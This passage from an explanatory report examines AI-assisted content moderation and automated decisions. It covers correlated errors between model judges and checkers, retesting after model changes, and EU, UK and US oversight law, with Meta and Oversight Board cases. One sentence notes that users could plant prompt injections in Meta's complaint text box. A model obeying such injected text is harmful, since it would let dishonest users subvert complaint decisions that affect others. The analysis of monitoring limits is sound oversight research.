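More recent models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared their choices with reference labels. They express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of judges,

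n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges built from five small open models, ρ was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much independent evidence as 3.5 judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

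Suppose a model and its checker are each wrong on 8% of yes-or-no cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of cases, and the checker would catch 92% of the model's errors. If both are wrong 7.7 times as often as that, on about 4.9% of cases, the checker catches only 38% of the model's errors. An office that audited the model with this checker would see the two disagree on about 6.1% of cases and might mistake this for the model's error rate, which is 8%.

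The checker is still useful for choosing which cases a person should review. The two models disagree on 6.1% of cases, and the first model is wrong in half of these. A reviewer who gets only these cases will find far more errors per hour than one who gets a random selection, in which 8% are wrong. But the first reviewer will not see the 4.9% of cases that both models get wrong.

A checker that differs more from the model may catch more of its errors. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. On a set of questions about safety, the mixed group did better,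 with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three. None of these tests involved moderation decisions, so a platform would have to repeat the comparison on its own posts.

Two systems of different types can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models that return a probability for each possible verdict. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model, and passing doubtful cases from one type to the other brought only small gains. Unclear conventions in the scoring rules may explain some of this, since two systems can misread the same rule in the same way.

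### Testing again after a change

An audit result applies only to the model, prompt and policy that produced the audited decisions. A new model may have a different error rate and a different tendency to escalate, as the 38-point difference within the GPT-5 family shows. An error predictor also needs new training data, because its weights fit the old model's signals. For example, when Meta told employees to replace Gemini with Muse Spark, error rates measured on Gemini would have been a poor guide to Muse Spark's.

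The test that needs the fewest human judgements is to run the old and new versions on the same recent cases before the new one takes effect. If they give different yes-or-no decisions on 400 of 10,000 cases, people only have to judge those 400 to find out which version makes fewer errors, because on the other 9,600 both are right or both are wrong. If the new version is right on 240 and the old one on 160, the error rate has fallen by 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Checking a separate random sample of 1,825 cases for each version would require about nine times as many judgements and leave a margin of 1.4 points.

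The office has to compare the two versions separately for each language and group, because an overall gain of 80 decisions could include a loss of 20 in Swahili. The comparison also doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, so the office still needs a random audit to know the new error rate.

A policy change also affects the reference labels. If a platform starts allowing authors to quote slurs in order to condemn them, the correct label for some old test cases changes from "violation" to "no violation". Experts have to relabel these cases before using them to test prompts, or a prompt that includes the new rule will score worse than one that omits it.

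Some changes come without notice, such as when a provider updates a model the office rents. The office can detect many of these by running the same few hundred cases every day and comparing the answers with the previous day's, which requires no new human labels. This won't detect changes in the cases themselves, such as new slang or a new kind of fraud, so random audits have to continue even when the system stays the same.

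After any change, the office can start with a stricter threshold, escalating more cases than the cost rule requires, and relax it once the new audit has enough cases. If the office needs an error rate below 1%, the audit needs at least 300 randomly chosen decisions without an error, and more if the auditors find one.

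## What do laws and outside bodies require of human oversight?

Laws mostly give people affected by a decision the right to know that a machine was involved, to get reasons, to reach a human, or to have the decision changed. EU law goes furthest on all four. Laws rarely specify what share of a model's errors human reviewers must catch. Regulators have mostly enforced access to forms and information, and have done little to test whether the people who review complaints correct mistakes.

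### Which of the three tasks are high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. The list includes much decision support about people, but not content moderation or research annotation.

| Task | On the high-risk list? | Main EU rules besides the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling texts for research | No | Data protection law, if the texts concern identifiable people |
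| Labelling data to train a high-risk system | No, but the system's developer must control the quality of the labelling | Data protection law, as above |
| Moderating posts | No | Digital Services Act |
| Ranking job applicants, assessing benefit claims, examining asylum claims, helping judges apply the law | Yes | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

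A system for a listed use can also be exempt from the duties if it does not materially influence the decision, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The developer of a tool that summarises asylum interviews in an EU country might claim this exemption, since an official still decides. But a summary that omits a police search can change the official's decision. Systems that rank job applicants can't use the exemption, because it doesn't cover profiling, the automated evaluation of a person.

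### Being told that a machine was involved

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that restricts a post or an account for breaking the law or the platform's rules must send the user a statement of reasons. The article's wording, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, covers demoting a post as well as removing it. The statement must disclose any use of automated means to find the post or make the decision. It need not name the type of system, so a user may learn that software removed a post but not whether the software was a language model.

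The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions that they fully automate. If an official signs the decision, this duty may not apply, even when a model wrote the draft. The AI Act will narrow this gap by requiring employers and public bodies that use listed high-risk systems to tell people even if the system only assists in decisions about them. The Act does not bind the Home Office, so people seeking asylum in Britain won't benefit.

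Where organisations must tell people that a model was used in their case, a regulator could check compliance by drawing 200 decisions at random and comparing the letters sent with the system's logs. This works only if the organisation records each use of a model. The US Department of Veterans Affairs could not identify which clinical records its staff had written with chat tools, so it could not have told the patients affected.

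### Being told how often the tools are wrong

Platforms covered by the DSA must also publish reports on their moderation at least once a year. Article 15 requires these reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. This could help test Meta employees' complaint that the company's models misread languages other than English, but platforms do not have to give separate figures for non-EU languages such as Arabic, Turkish or Swahili.

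Article 15 does not define the error rate, and the figure depends heavily on the definition chosen. In the earlier example of a million posts, the model flags 59,000 and 49,500 of those flags are wrong. The wrong flags amount to about 5% of all posts, but about 84% of flagged posts.

| Definition of the error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions as a share of all posts | 5% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 84% |
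| Flags reversed on appeal as a share of all flags, if a tenth of the wrongly flagged users appeal and half of them win | 4% |

A platform could publish any of these as its error rate. To make the figures comparable, a regulator would have to specify the formula and require platforms to apply it to an audit sample. The regulator should also require separate figures for language models and older classifiers.

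### Getting reasons

The statement of reasons must identify the rule the user broke and explain how the post broke it. A language model can write such an explanation for every removal. A regulator who reads a sample of statements can tell whether they are specific, but not whether the stated reasons affected the decisions.

In its February 2025 ruling on the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's highest court held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that produced the result. A complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that the company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

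An employer could check whether the reasons in its rejection letters reflect how its model decides by testing the model on altered files, as described earlier, and a regulator could ask for the results. If the reason given in a letter is a gap in the applicant's CV, but filling the gap changes the outcome in only 3 of 100 similar files, that reason poorly explains how the model decides.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision with serious adverse effects. The right covers decisions a person made with the system's help, to which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply. Because it applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

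### Complaints that a machine may not decide alone

Article 20 of the DSA lets users contest a restriction through the platform's internal complaint system, free of charge, for at least six months. Someone who reported illegal content can also contest a decision to leave it up. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Small companies are mostly exempt.

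This wording allows more than one arrangement. A moderator could read and decide each complaint, or approve a language model's proposed answer with one click. A platform might argue that it complies if staff supervise the system and read only a few complaints, but a complaint that nobody read seems to have been decided solely by automated means.

Readers can use published figures to identify the most implausible claims of human review. The largest platforms must report how many complaints they received and how many people moderate in each EU language. Suppose a platform reports a million complaints in six months and has 100 full-time staff to handle them, each working 850 hours in that time. The average complaint can then get at most about five minutes of review, or about 30 seconds if there are only ten staff.

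The European Commission made a similar measurement of account verification at X. It found that X's staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each application for verified status, too little to establish who the applicant was, as *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports. This finding was part of the case for the first DSA fine on a very large platform, €120 million. The fine concerned deceptive blue checkmarks, an inaccessible advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not complaints about moderation.

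A regulator could check whether reviewers catch mistakes by having independent moderators judge a random sample of rejected complaints, since review time alone doesn't show this. If the moderators found that 30 of 300 should have succeeded, about 10% of the platform's rejections would be wrong, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

### What the Commission has enforced against Meta

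In October 2025, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram seemed not to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*). Users could not explain why they disagreed or attach evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The person or system reviewing a complaint therefore had little information beyond the post that the platform had already judged.

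On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made Meta's commitments under the Digital Services Act (DSA) legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box to its complaint form and let users attach up to three files. It must also make the form for reporting illegal content reachable in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. According to the Commission, these changes secure the accessible reporting and complaint systems that the DSA requires (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Commission had already accepted commitments on complaint handling from the shopping platform AliExpress in June 2025 (European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025)).

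The text box should help a nurse who quoted an insult in order to reject it, because she can now explain why she quoted it. But if a language model reads the box, a dishonest user can use it for prompt injection. None of the reported commitments sets a minimum for human review or for the accuracy of complaint decisions, so Meta could keep them all and still reject valid complaints.

Meta also agreed to separate reports of illegal content from reports of posts that break its own rules. This makes the forms clearer, but which form a person uses may affect their rights, because the DSA's complaint rules for people who report posts focus on reports of illegal content. Someone who reports a fake video as "harassment" may therefore have a weaker claim to human review than someone who reports the same video as illegal.

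Because the Commission accepted commitments, it did not have to decide whether Meta broke the law. If it had proved a breach, it could have fined Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*. The Commission also adopted two decisions closing parts of the same investigation, because the conditions for continuing were not met. Outsiders may find such decisions hard to judge. Fabbri notes that the Commission generally keeps the evidence from its DSA investigations secret, and that the public saw its decision against X only because a US congressional committee released it.

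### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

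An organisation can try to avoid this rule by having a person sign each decision and arguing that it was not solely automated. In December 2023, the EU's highest court made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had turned down a loan applicant, who asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the data, and argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

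The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on the result. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank can't explain the score and the scoring company wouldn't have to.

The ruling could also apply to language models that score job applicants. Suppose a vendor's model scores 1,000 people, and a recruiter formally approves all 950 rejections but almost never departs from the scores. The vendor would then probably be making automated decisions, even if its contract says it only gives advice. It is less clear how the ruling applies to summaries. A summary can determine the outcome by leaving out a fact, but it contains no score for an official to follow.

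To apply this test, a regulator has to find out how strongly officials rely on the model. How often they follow it is not enough to show this, because a careful official will usually agree with an accurate model. The regulator can learn much more by also looking at the model's error rate. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases and officials depart from it in 1%, they leave at least four fifths of its errors uncorrected, even if every departure corrects an error.

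Courts have also looked at what reviewers do. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that their role was much more than symbolic. This is the strongest example here of a court testing human review in practice, but it involved a few drivers, and the judges did not measure how often the reviewers were right.

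### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. In judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act sets no minimum for the time a reviewer spends or the evidence they read, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

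The Act also relaxed the old rule, so an organisation may now fully automate most significant decisions if it informs the person and lets them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Asylum claims often depend on such data, so the Home Office has a strong reason to argue that its officials' involvement is meaningful.

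An official who reads the full transcript and uses the summary as a reminder would almost certainly meet the standard. It is less clear whether an official who reads only the summary would, because she makes the decision herself but from facts that the model selected. The regulator could ask for records of which transcripts officials opened and for how long. If an official had a 50-page transcript open for only 40 seconds, that would be hard to reconcile with the minister's assurance that officials read all the evidence.

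### A federal memo and a city law in the United States

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some narrower rules apply. Since April 2026, the White House budget office's memo M-25-21 has required federal agencies to meet minimum standards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test the system before use, monitor it, train the people who oversee it, and offer those affected a human review and an appeal where appropriate. They can also grant waivers. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs recommended treating the department's chat tools as high-impact, which would bring them under these standards.

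Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates must tell them at least ten business days in advance, have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and publish a summary of the audit. The audit compares selection rates between groups. For the earlier short list of 30 men and 20 women, it would show that the women's rate is 67% of the men's. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish this figure and keep using the tool.

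The law also applies only if the tool's score decides the matter alone, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer can avoid it by declaring that the score has the same weight as other factors, whatever its recruiters do in practice. Enforcement has also been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer department had examined 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

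### A duty to be aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to addressing the over-reliance on AI output that trials of human reviewers have found. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

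Article 26 also requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This should help an official who now needs her manager's consent to reject a recommendation, because she can't carry out the oversight the law describes without the authority to reject it herself.

Awareness is a low standard, though. Faulty advice misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training. An organisation could document training for every reviewer and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

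A regulator could ask for better evidence, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that an organisation's reviewers catch. Neither article sets a required catch rate, but an organisation whose reviewers catch 5% of planted errors would struggle to call its oversight effective. The duties start in December 2027, so regulators have not yet enforced them.

### Having the decision changed

The DSA gives the clearest right to have a decision changed. If a complaint shows that a platform's decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. If the complaint fails, the user can go to court or to an independent dispute body certified by an EU country, though the body's decisions do not bind the platform. The AI Act gives the affected person an explanation and a way to complain to a regulator, but no right to a different decision.

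In practice, people often get a decision changed because they are prominent or because it breaks some other law. The scholars who lost their humanities grants won because the terminations were unconstitutional, not under any rule about human review.

In October 2026, Meta removed accounts belonging to the "No Kings" protest movement on a weekend when the movement had planned demonstrations across the US. According to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), a company spokesman said a spike in an account's "reading" behaviour had triggered an automated action, apologised for the error, and said everything was working again. That description suggests a detector of unusual activity more than a language model judging posts. Critics suspected political suppression, and a Democratic senator called for an investigation.

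The Oversight Board said the accounts should have been in cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for certain accounts, and that this would probably have prevented the error. The Board also said it was unclear why Meta's election measures had not led to a much quicker correction. Cross-check could protect other well-known protest groups, but it does little for ordinary users whose accounts are closed by the same detector.

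### The Oversight Board on account bans

Losing an account is usually worse than losing a post, because the person also loses contacts, customers and years of messages. In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The Board upheld the ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face.

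In this case, the Board found that Meta had failed to review either threat promptly. Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and even then its first internal review removed a sexual insult but missed the threats. A second review found them. The Board pointed out that a user without such connections would have had no recourse.

More than 750 public comments described the opposite problem. Many commenters said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content when they had posted none. Others reported losing accounts that strangers had taken over. Commenters also described bans and appeal rejections that seemed fully automatic, and some said Meta rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls many of these reports anecdotal and did not investigate them individually. People with a grievance are also more likely to comment, so the number of comments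 is weak evidence of how often bans are wrong.

The Board also found Meta's rules hard to follow. Two pages gave different thresholds for a 30-day restriction on creating content, five strikes on one and ten on the other. On Instagram, the only penalty short of a ban was losing the ability to broadcast live, which many people never do. The banned user had received that penalty ten times.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations. Under these principles, users should be told the reason for a ban in a language they understand and what part automation played. They should still be able to see the reason and appeal after losing access, and to argue their case in writing. The Board does not consider an appeal effective if the platform runs the decision through the same automated process again.

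The Board asks for less human review than the DSA does. It wants platforms to prioritise "edge cases", while the DSA forbids deciding any covered complaint solely by automated means. The Board's approach would save a great deal of work, but someone has to identify the edge cases. If a model selects them by its own confidence, human reviewers will not see the cases in which it is confidently wrong. A ban for child abuse material after a hacker has used the account could easily be one of these cases, because the material is real but the account's owner is not responsible for it.

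The Board also wants platforms to publish how many accounts they ban under each rule, by region and language. Its list does not include the share of bans reversed on appeal. That figure would help outsiders judge whether appeals work, especially alongside an audit of failed appeals.

Before the Oversight Board ruled, Meta promised in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) to carry out the Board's decision. The Board upheld the ban, so Meta did not have to reverse it. The Board made no formal recommendations for Meta to respond to, but it expects to make some in later cases about accounts.

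### The Board's questions about language models

The Board's leaders had asked for more when they responded to Meta's plan in March. Besides published test results, Aswad and colleagues wanted regular audits of the models in use, with people correcting and retraining them, and independent oversight throughout the change. They worried that language models would in effect decide what people may say without being designed around human rights, and they offered to assess Meta's systems themselves.

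Meta has accepted part of this, saying it would ask regulators, outside experts and the Board for feedback during the transition and share both successes and problems (Meta). It has also given the Board early, confidential access to see the system at work, according to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (1 October 2026). The Board will use this access to write a report with guidance for all companies that moderate with language models.

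For that report, the Board asked the public how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, which cases platforms should pass to people, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the systems. It also asked for research on languages with little training text and on images, video and audio.

Confidential access may let the Board find problems that Meta would not publish, but readers will need figures to check its conclusions. The most useful figures would be error rates by language and type of rule, from an audit by people outside Meta. Meta can ignore the Board's general advice, so an EU regulator that can demand the same data and impose fines would be better placed to get the errors fixed.
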